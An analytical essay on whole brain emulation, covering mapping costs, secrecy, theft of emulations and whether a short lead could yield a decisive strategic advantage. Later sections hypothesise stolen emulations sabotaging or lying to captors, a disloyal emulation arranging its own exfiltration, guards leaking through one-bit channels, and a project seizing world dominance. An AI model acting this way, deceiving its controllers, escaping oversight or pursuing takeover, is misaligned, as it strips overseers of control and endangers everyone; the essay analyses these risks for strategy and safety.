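The roundworm *C. elegans* is the best evidence that an open map is not enough to emulate a brain. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has been building a public simulation since 2011. Its simulated worm can wriggle forward but, unlike a real one, does not learn or find its way to food. When other researchers stimulated neurons in real worms one at a time, the signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, partly because some signals travel outside the synapses.

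Modellers mainly lack recordings of neural activity. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing single cells. The best attempts covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, usually too slowly to catch individual spikes. Full recordings of mammal brains will probably be impossible for a long time, so researchers would have to learn from small animals the rules by which a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, then apply them to scans of larger brains. Nobody has such rules yet, and the field has not agreed on how to test whether an emulation is accurate.

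Brain mapping is getting much cheaper. The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Two newer methods could reduce this further. E11 Bio, a non-profit, gives neurons coloured protein labels so that software can tell them apart. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, Google's PATHFINDER software cuts human checking by a factor of about 80.

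Even the wider group of people whose work in neuroscience, hardware or software directly overlaps with brain emulation probably numbers no more than 5,000. A firm that hired a few dozen of the right ones could hold a large share of the world's know-how, and the rest of the field would notice they had left.

### When a project would have to stop publishing

Some of the work is already commercial. *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation* (Nemitz, 2026) reports that Eon plans to move on to mouse and human brains and to collect its own data. A forum post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, says a company called Flourish has $500 million and wants to find the brain's "core algorithm". Zanichelli and colleagues recommend more startups and other specialised organisations, because university laboratories are poorly suited to large engineering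 projects. They put their own datasets, figures and code online, but a company with investors might not share its work.

Researchers' openness today is weak evidence of how open they will be later. Nobody can make much money from a simulated fly, and American physicists published their work on fission until it looked useful for a bomb.

The table sets out when secrecy would begin to matter, using Schons's rough dates and costs from early 2026.

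| Accurate emulation of | Date | Cost | What a rival would gain if the project published everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| A zebrafish larva or fly | 2029–2034 | About $100 million | Which biological details matter, and rules for inferring function from structure |
| A mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Proof that the rules work in a mammal, and plans for a large scanning plant |
| A human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Everything |

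Schons thinks the mouse emulation could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and that the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from many people's data, rather than copies of one person with memories and skills. A generic emulation might still be useful, but the owner would have to train it before it could do a surgeon's job.

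A project that wanted a monopoly would probably have to keep secret the rules for inferring function from structure. Once those were public, any rich rival could start building a scanning plant, and the first project would keep only its head start in construction. It could go on publishing wiring maps for a while, since a map is much less useful to a rival without the rules.

On Schons's dates, the project would go silent in the early or mid-2030s and stay silent for a decade or more. It would lose the volunteers and outside laboratories that made FlyWire possible, while its rivals continued to share results with each other. Its sudden silence might also attract attention, as the missing fission papers did in 1942.

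Fundraising makes the timing worse. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that researchers will need validated emulations of small animals to justify the much larger investment in emulating mammals. A project would therefore have to show funders its results at about the time it most wanted to keep them secret. It could require a confidentiality agreement, but every investor who turned it down would still have learned that the method worked.

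### Eckersley and Sandberg on openness and stolen computers

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg, who had co-written the 2008 roadmap, argue that whether open research makes emulation safer depends largely on computer security. They conclude that it does if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but that openness may be more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively lean towards the first possibility, and so favour open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

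Eckersley and Sandberg's main security concern is that computing time, which they call CPU cycles, could be stolen. An emulation needs a great deal of hardware, so where owners can enforce their property rights, anyone who wants a million copies has to buy or rent enough machines to run them. That limits how quickly one group can gain power and gives others time to respond. If computing time is easy to steal, the limit disappears, and they think emulation would then be more likely to destabilise relations between states.

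The danger is greatest if the emulation is a good hacker. Suppose one copy can break into enough machines each month to run a second copy, which then does the same. After a year there would be 4,096 copies, all running on other people's computers. Whoever controlled them would have needed little money, and could use them to steal more secrets or disable a rival's machines.

If computers are secure, open software would let several companies and states make emulations. Each could run only as many as its own hardware allowed, so none could easily dominate the others. Outside experts could also look for faults in the software. If computers are insecure, an attacker would already have the open emulation software and would need to steal only the machines.

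But keeping the software secret might not help much in an insecure world either, because an attacker who can take over a data centre can probably also copy its files. Secrecy would still keep emulations from weaker attackers for a while, since they might be able to steal computing time from careless owners but not break into the project. The choice between openness and secrecy therefore matters most when security is good enough to stop criminals but not leading states. RAND judged in 2024 that no AI company could withstand the most capable states, so AI companies appear to be roughly in that position now.

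The hardware requirements would protect against theft at first, because even the simplest human emulation would need tens of thousands of closely linked AI chips. A hacker could not run it at a useful speed on a million scattered home computers. They would need a whole data centre, and its owner would soon notice that it had stopped doing its usual work. This protection would weaken as emulations became smaller. A simulated fly already runs on one card, which any thief could use without being noticed.

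Eckersley and Sandberg also think it would be safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. That argument is somewhat weaker than it was in 2014, because AI companies have since built data centres that could run a number of human-scale emulations soon after the first one worked. A long period in which slow computers limit emulation's effects now looks less likely.

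### The risk of helping AI developers

The forum post that mentions Flourish opposes both open and closed emulation research. It supposes that a true human emulation would be valuable, perhaps even the safest route to superhuman intelligence, because it would start with human values. But it warns that long before researchers could emulate a whole person, they would understand parts of how the brain learns and thinks, and AI developers would be the first to use them. The post calls these parts partial brain emulations. It argues that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, and that most projects would end in that range.

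Its author sees no good way round this. A sealed project would have to finish a huge research programme without leaks, which the author finds implausible because staff change jobs and merely knowing that something is possible helps others do it. Researchers could try to copy a brain without understanding it, but their data would have gaps. If they filled those gaps with machine learning, the result would become less human while still getting more capable.

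This conflicts with another suggestion that Eckersley and Sandberg held less firmly, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. The fly evidence partly supports each side. Shiu's team predicted a surprising amount from wiring and one adjustable number, with little theory of how the brain works, but the model failed where the wiring left something out.

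The post's author, who claims no expertise in neuroscience, concedes that AI developers do not seem to have taken many ideas from brain research so far, and that mapping connectomes may be harmless or even useful. Today's fly simulations, which do not learn, probably give AI developers very little. The author compares an emulation that could think for only a minute, without forming new memories, to a current language model, which AI companies already have.

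The objection would become much stronger once researchers learned how neurons change with experience. A useful human emulation needs this knowledge, and an AI developer might be able to use it without scanning anyone. It is also one of the things a would-be monopolist would most want to keep secret. A project that stopped publishing at that stage could cite safety, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether it was also protecting its lead.

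## When the stolen software is a person

A fly simulation runs equally well for anyone who downloads it, but a human emulation would remember who it worked for and might refuse to work for anyone else. That could make a stolen copy less useful to the thief, though the thief could lie to the emulated person or frighten them into cooperating. Nobody has ever stolen an emulation, so the arguments on both sides rest on economic reasoning and fiction, and they deserve less confidence than arguments from the history of the atomic bomb.

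### What emulations would fear

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy in which emulations do almost all the work. A few let anyone copy and run them, but most fear "mind-theft". A thief could torture a stolen copy, enslave it, expose its secrets, or profit from someone else's investment in it.

Hanson had already described the first two dangers in a 1994 article for the magazine Extropy. If pirates stole one copy of an emulation, millions of copies could be "tortured into working as slaves" in hidden places. Torture would leave no physical evidence on an emulation, so anyone who recovered a copy might not be able to tell whether it had been tortured.

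An emulation would know secrets that its owner never wrote down, such as a colleague's weaknesses or details of the template's private life. Hanson thinks emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states. If that also worked on an unwilling emulation, a thief could learn some of what it refused to tell.

Most of the investment lost to theft is what the owner spent teaching the emulation a profession. To recover that money, the owner would charge well above the cost of running each copy. A thief, who has no training costs to recover, could charge less.

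Hanson doubts that slavery would be very profitable, because he expects competition to push wages down towards the cost of hardware. Once scans of 1,000 people are competing for jobs, and there are as many useful adjustments to their minds, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of that cost. There is no such competition during a monopoly, so theft would be most profitable then. Suppose an emulated engineer's work sells for $200,000 a year and the computers cost $50,000. A thief would make $150,000 a year from each copy, but only $10,000 if competition later pushed the price down to $60,000.

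### Protections and their costs

In Extropy, Hanson suggested that emulations might prefer to live in physical bodies, with skulls that destroy their contents if someone breaks in or the emulation gives a command. Without strong encryption, they might also refuse to travel as data. Both precautions would be inconvenient. To an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, an hour's drive would seem to last six weeks.

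A skull could also destroy its contents by mistake, so the emulation would want backups, and each backup is another file to steal. Hanson expects that emulations could eventually afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five minutes of experience. With 8-petabyte files, that would take 2.3 exabytes per day of experience unless they saved only the changes. An early project would have to keep far fewer backups, which would reduce the risk of theft.

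The owner could go further and build hardware that never lets anyone read out the emulation. This would prevent a thief from copying it, but it would also prevent the owner from doing so, leaving them with one expensive worker instead of many.

Hanson expects surveillance, better operating systems and tiny identity tags to help protect property, and he expects mind-theft to cause great moral outrage. He also expects emulations to want reliable records of how they had been copied. Customers could ask to see those records before hiring an emulation, which would make stolen workers hard to sell openly. None of these protections would hinder a government that used its stolen copies for secret research.

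Fear of theft could also make it harder to recruit templates. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, mentions the worry that someone with other interests might control the system on which one's mind runs. It notes that this worry may be greater for people who believe the emulation would really be them. Those people are also the most likely to volunteer, because they would see emulation as a way to survive, and a project known for poor security might lose them.

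### Piracy when software does the work

Shulman argued in 2010 that the temptation to pirate emulations would be greater than for any existing software, because labour is such a large share of business costs. A firm with costs of $10 million, for example, might spend $6 million on staff and $200,000 on software. Pirating all its software would cut its costs by 2%, while replacing its staff with pirated emulations could save most of the 60% it spends on them, depending on what the computers cost. Patents and copyright might help the lawful owner, but Shulman expected great practical and ethical difficulties in using them to control copies of a person.

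The lawful copies could also cause trouble by making too many copies of themselves. If an improved emulation copied itself as much as it could, wages would quickly fall to the cost of running it, and whoever had paid for the improvement would earn little. Shulman thought one of his self-sacrificing superorganisms could avoid this. Its members would share the same stable values, so without being forced by a court, they could all limit their copying, keep their price high and spend the profits on further improvements.

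Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that such a group would still need property rights. Its members might be less tempted to steal from one another, but copies of other people could still rob or enslave them. Once a legal system existed to prevent that, applying it within the group would take little extra effort, probably less than keeping everyone's values the same. He added that members with identical values could still coordinate poorly.

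Hanson is right that shared values do not stop outsiders. A loyal family of copies can limit its own numbers, but a pirate decides how many stolen copies to run. Hanson's remedy, property rights, works only if a court can reach the pirate. If a foreign government has the file, neither family loyalty nor the law limits the copying, and the owner has to hope that the emulation won't cooperate.

### The brain scan in "Lena"

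"Lena" (2021), a short story by the British programmer Sam Hughes (who writes as qntm), describes an emulation that nearly always cooperates. The title refers to a *Playboy* photograph of the model Lena Forsén. Engineers copied a cropped version for decades to test image-processing software.

The story is written as an encyclopaedia article about the first human brain scan that a computer could run. Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate, agrees to the scan in 2031, and at first laboratories copy it only with his permission. Others later share it without asking, and the courts decide that he has no right to control it. It becomes the most widely copied brain scan in the world. Better compression also shrinks the file from about an exabyte, too large for almost anyone to move, to a few terabytes, which makes it easy to share.

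People like using the scan because Acevedo wakes up cheerful, expecting to take part in an experiment, while most people scanned after him panic when they wake. His users have found by trial and error that he works willingly if they tell him the date is soon after his scan.

The story is not evidence that a real emulation would behave like this, and Hughes later wrote a post titled "'Lena' isn't about uploading". A reader who mentions that post in an online discussion, *Lena by qntm (2021)*, calls the story a parable about slavery and labour rights. The reader also points out a plot hole. The operators repeat their routine for winning an emulation's cooperation every time they start one, but a real thief would probably think to do it once and save the result.

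### Refusal, sabotage and false answers

A stolen emulation could refuse to work, or it could pretend to help while working slowly or giving false answers. The harder its work was to check, the more this would hurt the thief. A thief could test a computer program by running it, but a false step in a protocol for preserving brain tissue might stay hidden for years. Sabotage would be a bigger problem for a thief who wanted to make new emulations than for one who wanted to sell routine work.

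The thief would also have to keep the emulation sane. Hanson wrote in Extropy that an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. But even crude eyes and fingers might be enough for writing novels or doing mathematics, so the thief could still get useful work out of it in a hidden data centre.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thought owners could force emulations to work. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), he asked why owners would not threaten them with pain and death, as Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union did with their slaves. Hanson answered that slaves in those countries were not known for high productivity. *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's review of the economic literature, notes that owners usually threatened pain to make slaves do specific things they disliked. Such threats work best when the owner knows what to demand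 and can see whether the slave has done it. If a thief orders an emulated engineer to come up with a new idea, the engineer can always claim not to have one.

A thief with several copies could partly get around this by testing some to find out what the person can really do, then threatening the others if they did less. This would expose an emulation that translated too slowly, but it would be less useful for research, where nobody knows in advance how long a discovery should take.

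Experts have sometimes done excellent work under coercion. Andrei Tupolev, who later copied the B-29 for Stalin, designed the Tu-2, one of the best Soviet bombers of the war, while he was a prisoner of the secret police. But he was working for his own country and could hope for release. A thief would have to offer a stolen emulation something similar, or convince it that it was still working for its own side.

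### Trying again from the saved file

If an emulation refuses, the thief can restart it from the saved file and try something else. The emulation remembers nothing of the earlier attempt, while the thief remembers all of it. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt to persuade the emulated person had a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. The real odds could be better, because the thief learns from each failure. They could also be zero, if nothing would persuade that person.

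Hanson suggested in Extropy that someone might change emulations' values by combining drugs or torture with experiments rerun from identical starting points. He did not advocate this and suspected that nobody would need it, because people's values already vary so much. If emulations can suffer, a thief could repeat the same atrocity hundreds of times and leave the victim with no memory of it.

Restarting takes computing time, which would be scarce at first. If each attempt lasted one day of the emulation's experience, 300 attempts would take 300 days at human speed. Miller imagined that the first emulation might need ten seconds to do one second of thinking, in which case the attempts would take more than eight years. At ten times human speed they would take a month. A thief could shorten this by running several copies at once, but few thieves would have enough computing power to do that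 with an early emulation.

The thief also has to work out whether the emulation is cooperating. That is easy when it starts writing good software, but a thief who asks for a scanning protocol can't immediately tell whether the engineer is lying. Comparing the answers of many copies would help, since lies made up on the spot would probably differ. If the engineer had prepared a false protocol before the file was saved, however, all the copies could give the same wrong answer, and the trick would fail only when one of them admitted it.

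Deception might work better than persuasion. The thief could put the emulation in a copy of its usual virtual office and give it an ordinary day's work. The illusion might not have to last long. Hanson expects "spurs" to do most emulated work. These are short-lived copies that finish or retire by the end of a working day, and many of their tasks would take about an hour. A copy that exists for an hour has little time to notice that something is wrong or to learn, so this approach would suit routine tasks much better than a long research project.

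The project could prepare its emulations for theft by staging fake thefts. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend some time in simulations that they can't tell from reality. An emulation that later finds itself in an unusual situation may suspect a simulation and be especially loyal. A stolen emulation might refuse to help the thief because it thought its employer was watching. But the thief could pose as the employer, tell the emulation it had passed the test, and send it back to work.

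A secret phrase that begins every genuine working day has a similar weakness. The emulation has to know the phrase to recognise it, so a thief who got it out of one copy could use it on all the others.

Much would depend on the template's character. In Extropy, Hanson expected investors to look for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. A pliable worker would probably also be easier for a thief to manage. In "Lena", Acevedo's scan spreads widely partly because he is easy to work with. A stubborn person who cared deeply about the project would make a safer template but perhaps a more difficult employee.

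### Emulations as guards and as insiders

The first project could use some of its emulations as guards. Sending a level-4 emulation over a 10-gigabit line takes 74 days, so a guard running at ten times human speed would have about two years of its own time to notice the transfer. At first, though, each guard would need tens of thousands of AI chips that could otherwise run a worker. Human guards with ordinary monitoring software would be much cheaper until the cost of emulation fell.

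A guard that can read everything could also leak any of it. Hanson suggests that short-lived police copies could study private information and report only the crimes they find. He also describes a "safe", a sealed environment that returns a single bit, a yes or no, before the copies inside it end. At one bit per inspection, a disloyal guard would need 16,000 inspections to leak a 2-kilobyte page. But an honest guard could report only that something was wrong, not what it was.

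Losing an emulated guard's file would be dangerous even if the guard knew nothing about brain scanning. A thief could rehearse a break-in against the stolen copy, restarting it until some lie or argument worked, and then use that lie or argument on the real guards. The project would have to replace its guards after any suspected theft.

Even a carefully chosen template could be secretly disloyal, in which case every copy would be too. This would defeat the common precaution of requiring two people to approve anything sensitive. If two unrelated employees each have a 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that both are is 1 in 10,000. If they are copies of the same person with the same grievance, the chance is still about 1 in 100.

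The project could avoid this by using several templates. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper about whom to emulate first, proposes uploading a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, in case one of them behaves badly as an emulation. Shulman proposed a more detailed scheme for enforcing treaties between countries run by superorganisms. Copies from each side would inspect together, and each could raise the alarm independently. They could send only short, public messages, to prevent hidden codes. Regularly restoring the inspectors to an earlier saved state would prevent them from using what they had seen against the country they inspected.

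Similar teams could guard an emulation project. If each of five templates had an independent 1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one was disloyal would be almost 5%, but the chance that two or more were would be only about 0.1%. More templates would therefore make the project safer only if no template could send out files on its own.

A disloyal emulation might also arrange its own theft. A rival could offer it pay, computers of its own and a promise never to delete it. The emulation could not enforce that promise after it left. The rival could break the promise and then start a saved copy that remembered the offer but not the broken promise.

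A badly treated emulation might take the risk anyway. Hanson warned in Extropy that treating emulations as property, or like slaves, could be especially unwise, because slaves and other segregated classes have often rebelled. He was thinking of revolt, but the same treatment could encourage defection. An emulation with wages, legal rights and friends at the project would have more to lose by trusting a rival.

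## How much a short lead is worth when growth is fast

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and gained surprisingly little from them, partly because it still had only 50 in 1948. An emulation project might gain much more in four years, or even in four months. Once it had one good emulation, it could run as many copies as its hardware allowed and have them work on making emulations cheaper. The value of a lead therefore depends on how long it lasts and how much the leader can improve in that time.

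### Past leads and the speed of a takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, asks whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough for complete world domination. His answer depends on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the "takeoff", the period in which machine intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. If the takeoff is shorter than the head start, the leader completes it before any other project starts its own.

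To estimate the head start, Bostrom looked at six technologies that both superpowers wanted during the Cold War.

| Technology | Approximate gap between the superpowers |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 60 months |

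A fast takeoff, in Bostrom's sense, takes hours, days or weeks, so a project with almost any of these leads would go through it alone. Several projects would go through a slow takeoff together, since it takes years or decades. Bostrom thinks technological leads have shortened because knowledge now spreads faster. China once kept silk-making to itself for over two thousand years, and Europeans learned to make porcelain about a thousand years after the Chinese did.

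Six cases are a small sample, and the gaps depend on definitions. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb, so a looser definition would cut that gap by three quarters. The second country often benefited from spying and published information, so the gaps already reflect some theft. The gaps are probably a better guide to a race between two well-funded emulation projects than to one in which the rival starts only after the first success.

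*Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, highlights the point that a rival could also begin its takeoff before the leader had finished and still end up far behind. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system that has been doubling in capability every 18 months starts to contribute to its own improvement. Its next doubling takes 7.5 months, and after about 18 months it is a thousand times as capable as at the start. By then, a rival one month behind on the same path would have improved about 25-fold, and a rival six months behind less than fourfold. The equation behind this example gives infinite capability soon afterwards, so it can describe only the early part of a takeoff.

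### Kokotajlo's argument for a lead of months

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that a single project could get far enough ahead to dominate even in a slower takeoff. Many people who expect such a takeoff disagree. The essay starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Under that forecast, Kokotajlo puts the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

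He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, steamships with iron hulls had made the best wooden fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then. Technology projects quite often have leads of that length.

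The 30-year figure is based on great powers, which already had large armies, factories and supplies of fuel. A company with equally advanced technology would have none of these. The figure is also doubtful for wars against nuclear states, since a country with weapons 30 years ahead of its enemy's could still lose several cities to nuclear strikes.

Kokotajlo next claimed that leaks and successful spying would not also become 10 to 100 times faster. He expected only a small increase, because people would still work in companies and governments much like today's. New technology might help both spies and the people trying to stop them. He was not very confident about this and wanted someone to study it in depth. He also thought a leading project could live on its investors' money for about five years, so it would not have to sell its secrets.

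The claim about leaks seems right for some kinds of leak and wrong for others. A spy still needs years to rise to a trusted position, and sending a level-4 emulation over a 10-gigabit line takes 74 days however fast anyone thinks. But Anthropic reported that a competitor began collecting a new model's answers within 24 hours of its release. Emulated staff running at ten times human speed would also have ten years in every calendar year to develop a grievance or make a careless mistake. If the risk of a leak depends on experienced time, faster emulations would leak sooner, unless the owner kept resetting them.

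In Kokotajlo's scenario, the best AI companies stop publishing, and the leader starts a year ahead. Spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months, which he compares to 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, however, six months would equal 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

### The mistake in the argument

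Kokotajlo later withdrew the main argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He had expected the leader's stock of secret ideas to grow, and took this to mean that its lead in time would grow too. But when everyone makes progress faster, a rival needs less time to find the same number of ideas.

Suppose the leader has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If the rival starts gaining ideas ten times faster, at 300 a year, the same 90 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 900 ideas that the rival lacks.

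Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. Public research is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. If only 10% of the leader's progress comes from its own work and 90% comes from public discoveries, its lead in ideas grows slightly while its lead in time shrinks a great deal.

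He concludes that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thinks a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a project that managed to keep it. He also thinks a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage.

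A reader asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". If it does, a leader could become more dangerous even as its lead in time shrank. How many times more capable the leader is than its rival would then be a more useful measure than the lead in time.

The correction also matters less for emulation than for the kind of takeoff Kokotajlo had in mind, at least while the monopoly lasts. If only one project has emulated researchers, it may do most of the new research on emulations itself, and its rivals will get little help from public discoveries. The first theft of a working emulation would change this, because a rival would then have emulated researchers too.

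### A rival that is always a few months behind

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, separates the length of a lead from the speed of growth. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every T months, and a rival always reaches the leader's present level d months later. Capability here could mean how much emulated work a project gets from one chip. The delay d includes both the time the rival takes to get hold of an improvement and the copying delay before it can use it. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

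2^(d/T).

| Rival's delay | Doubling every 15 years | Every year | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.004 | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 6 months | 1.02 | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 year | 1.05 | 2 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 4 years | 1.2 | 16 | 65,536 | About 280 trillion |

The world economy has recently doubled about every fifteen years. At that pace, a four-year lead makes the leader only 1.2 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, a six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable, and a one-month lead makes it twice as capable. The one-year lead that Hanson expected the first emulation project to have could therefore be worth very little or a great deal, depending on the growth rate.

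The largest numbers in the table are not forecasts. No technology could double 48 times in four years without running into some limit.

The model also shows Kokotajlo's mistake in another way. If growth goes from one doubling every 15 years to one a month, it becomes 180 times faster. If copying speeds up by the same factor, a four-year delay shrinks to eight days, and the leader is still 1.2 times as capable as the rival. Faster growth makes a lead more valuable only if the rival's copying speeds up by less.

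Some parts of the delay in stealing an emulation would shrink more than others. Emulated engineers could study a stolen file quickly, but they could not shorten the 74 days needed to send it. If the leader doubled its capability every month, it would improve more than fivefold during the transfer. A thief might avoid this delay in later thefts by taking only the updates to the emulation software, which would probably be much smaller than the emulation itself.

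A scanning plant would take a rival much longer to copy, but that delay would matter only for work that needed fresh scans.

### Hardware as the remaining advantage after a theft

Shulman's growth relation, from the debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, takes account of hardware as well as knowledge. Let s be a project's knowledge of how to make and run emulations, h its hardware, and e(s) the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

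ds/dt = h × e(s).

More hardware means more emulated researchers, and so does better knowledge, because it makes each researcher cheaper to run. In the simplest version, e is proportional to s, so e = k·s for some constant k. Knowledge then grows exponentially:

s(t) = s(0) × exp(k·h·t).

It doubles every (ln 2)/(k·h), so a project with twice the hardware doubles its knowledge in half the time.

Suppose the leader has twice its rival's hardware and doubles its knowledge every year. The rival steals everything the leader knows in a single theft and can use it immediately. The two projects then have equal knowledge, but the leader still has twice the hardware.

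| Years after the theft | Leader's knowledge | Rival's knowledge | Leader's emulated researchers for each one the rival has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 8 |

After the theft, the rival knows as much as the leader, but the leader gets ahead again because it has more researchers. In general, the ratio of the leader's knowledge to the rival's grows as exp(k(h₁ − h₂)t), where h₁ is the leader's hardware and h₂ is the rival's.

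Repeated theft prevents this. If the rival steals the newest knowledge once a year, the leader's knowledge grows to about 1.4 times the rival's before each theft, which erases the lead. If the rival instead receives everything continuously but d months late, the ratio of their knowledge stays at 2^(d/T), as in the simpler model. The leader can run twice as many researchers at any level of knowledge, so its total advantage is twice the knowledge ratio.

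A single theft could end the lead of a developer with less hardware than its rival. A year after the theft, a rival with twice the hardware would know twice as much as the original leader. A small company that made the first emulation through a clever idea would be in this position if a large state stole its work. The company's own government could help by giving it more computers, which is another reason to expect a state to become involved.

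The obvious way for a leader to get more hardware is to earn money and buy it. Bostrom notes that the only project with emulations might buy computing power cheaply, since nobody else would bid what an emulation's work is worth. If several competing projects had emulations, they would bid up the price until running one more copy cost about as much as it earned.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a RAND report on artificial general intelligence, describes a possible "hardware moat". The leader spends its income on more computing infrastructure, which improves its AI and lets it sell more services, raising its income further. This can continue even if the underlying technology spreads fairly freely, because a rival that knows how to do everything the leader does may still have too little money to build as much.

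The report uses 4,000 simulations of competition between a leader and a follower. In 40% to 60% of them, depending on the length of the initial lead and how quickly investment could adjust, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still growing. Only 82 simulations reached that gap through accumulation alone, mostly through the hardware moat. In the rest of these cases, AI sped up its own improvement. The median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improvement and 14.5 years with accumulation alone, although some leaders took only three years.

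These percentages depend on the chosen assumptions and are not real-world probabilities. The model has only two blocs, leaves out alliances and measures income instead of military power. Even so, it suggests hardware alone is a fairly slow route to dominance. Its median of 14.5 years is almost three times the longest lead in Bostrom's table, so a rival with stolen emulations would have time to respond.

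The best response depended on how the leader was pulling ahead. One simulated policy slowed the leader's research and restricted its access to computing. When the follower began this at a fivefold income gap, the policy prevented a hundredfold gap in over 90% of cases driven by accumulation, but in only 12% of those driven by self-improvement. A weak policy begun early usually worked better than a strong one begun late. An emulation project could therefore gain a great deal by hiding its income, because its rivals might not notice the gap until it was too large.

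### What could slow the leader down

Exponential growth in these models depends on knowledge being equally easy to add to at every stage. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Suppose the number of researchers per unit of hardware rises only with the square root of knowledge. If k·h is 1 per year and the leader starts with one unit of knowledge, its knowledge after t years is

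s(t) = (1 + t/2)².

After the first year, the leader knows 2.25 times as much as a rival one year behind, but after ten years the ratio has fallen to about 1.2, because each further year adds proportionally less knowledge. A hardware advantage keeps more of its value than a one-year lead does. If the rival steals all the leader's knowledge once and has half the leader's hardware, the leader's advantage still grows, but its knowledge never exceeds four times the rival's.

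Improvement in emulations may also eventually stop. If the easy savings that Hanson expected came to a factor of a thousand, or about ten doublings, a leader that doubled its capability every month would exhaust them in ten months. A rival six months behind would be 64 times less capable from the sixth month to the tenth, then catch up fully by the sixteenth. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, or turn it into something that lasted longer, such as more hardware.

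Doubling every month would be extraordinarily fast. KatjaGrace's guide quotes Hanson, who worked on AI for nine years, as saying that he never saw one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered much more. If emulations improve in the same way, growth may be slower and a short lead worth less. But a million emulated engineers could work on many details at once, if the project had enough computers to run them.

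The supply of hardware may also grow slowly. Bostrom thinks specially designed chips could give one or two orders of magnitude more computing power, but he notes that new factories normally take several years to build. A leader that had already bought the available chips would have to wait for more, however rich it was. Its rivals would face the same shortage, so an early advantage in hardware could last. Stolen computing time could reduce that advantage once emulations became small enough to run on it.

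In his debate with Shulman, Hanson objected that wealth does not by itself make emulations cheaper. This is a good criticism of any argument that equates money with technical progress. In Shulman's relation, money can increase h, but somebody still has to discover how to run more researchers on each machine. Extra hardware speeds up that research once emulations are doing it, so the objection is strongest at the beginning, when human engineers do most of the work and emulations cost more than they earn.

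### How far ahead a project would need to be

A project that is 64 times as capable as its nearest rival may still be much weaker than the rest of the world combined. In a contribution to Katja Grace's guide, Christiano calculates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely, because small groups usually sell a new technology to people who can use it on a larger scale.

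A 10,000-fold gain takes a little over 13 doublings, so the project would have to double its productivity about every two weeks to achieve it within a six-month lead. A government that spent $100 billion could reach the same output with a hundredfold gain, or a doubling about every four weeks. A short lead is therefore more dangerous when a large state holds it than when a small company does, even if their emulations are equally good.

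One reader objected that a project would not need to outproduce the whole world, because it could concentrate on a few targets, such as the main powers' armed forces, or steal what others produced. Christiano answered that theft and war also require people and equipment, and that others would be more likely to seize an economically dominant firm's property than to let it seize theirs. He accepted that a project could still succeed if the change was very fast and took the world by surprise.

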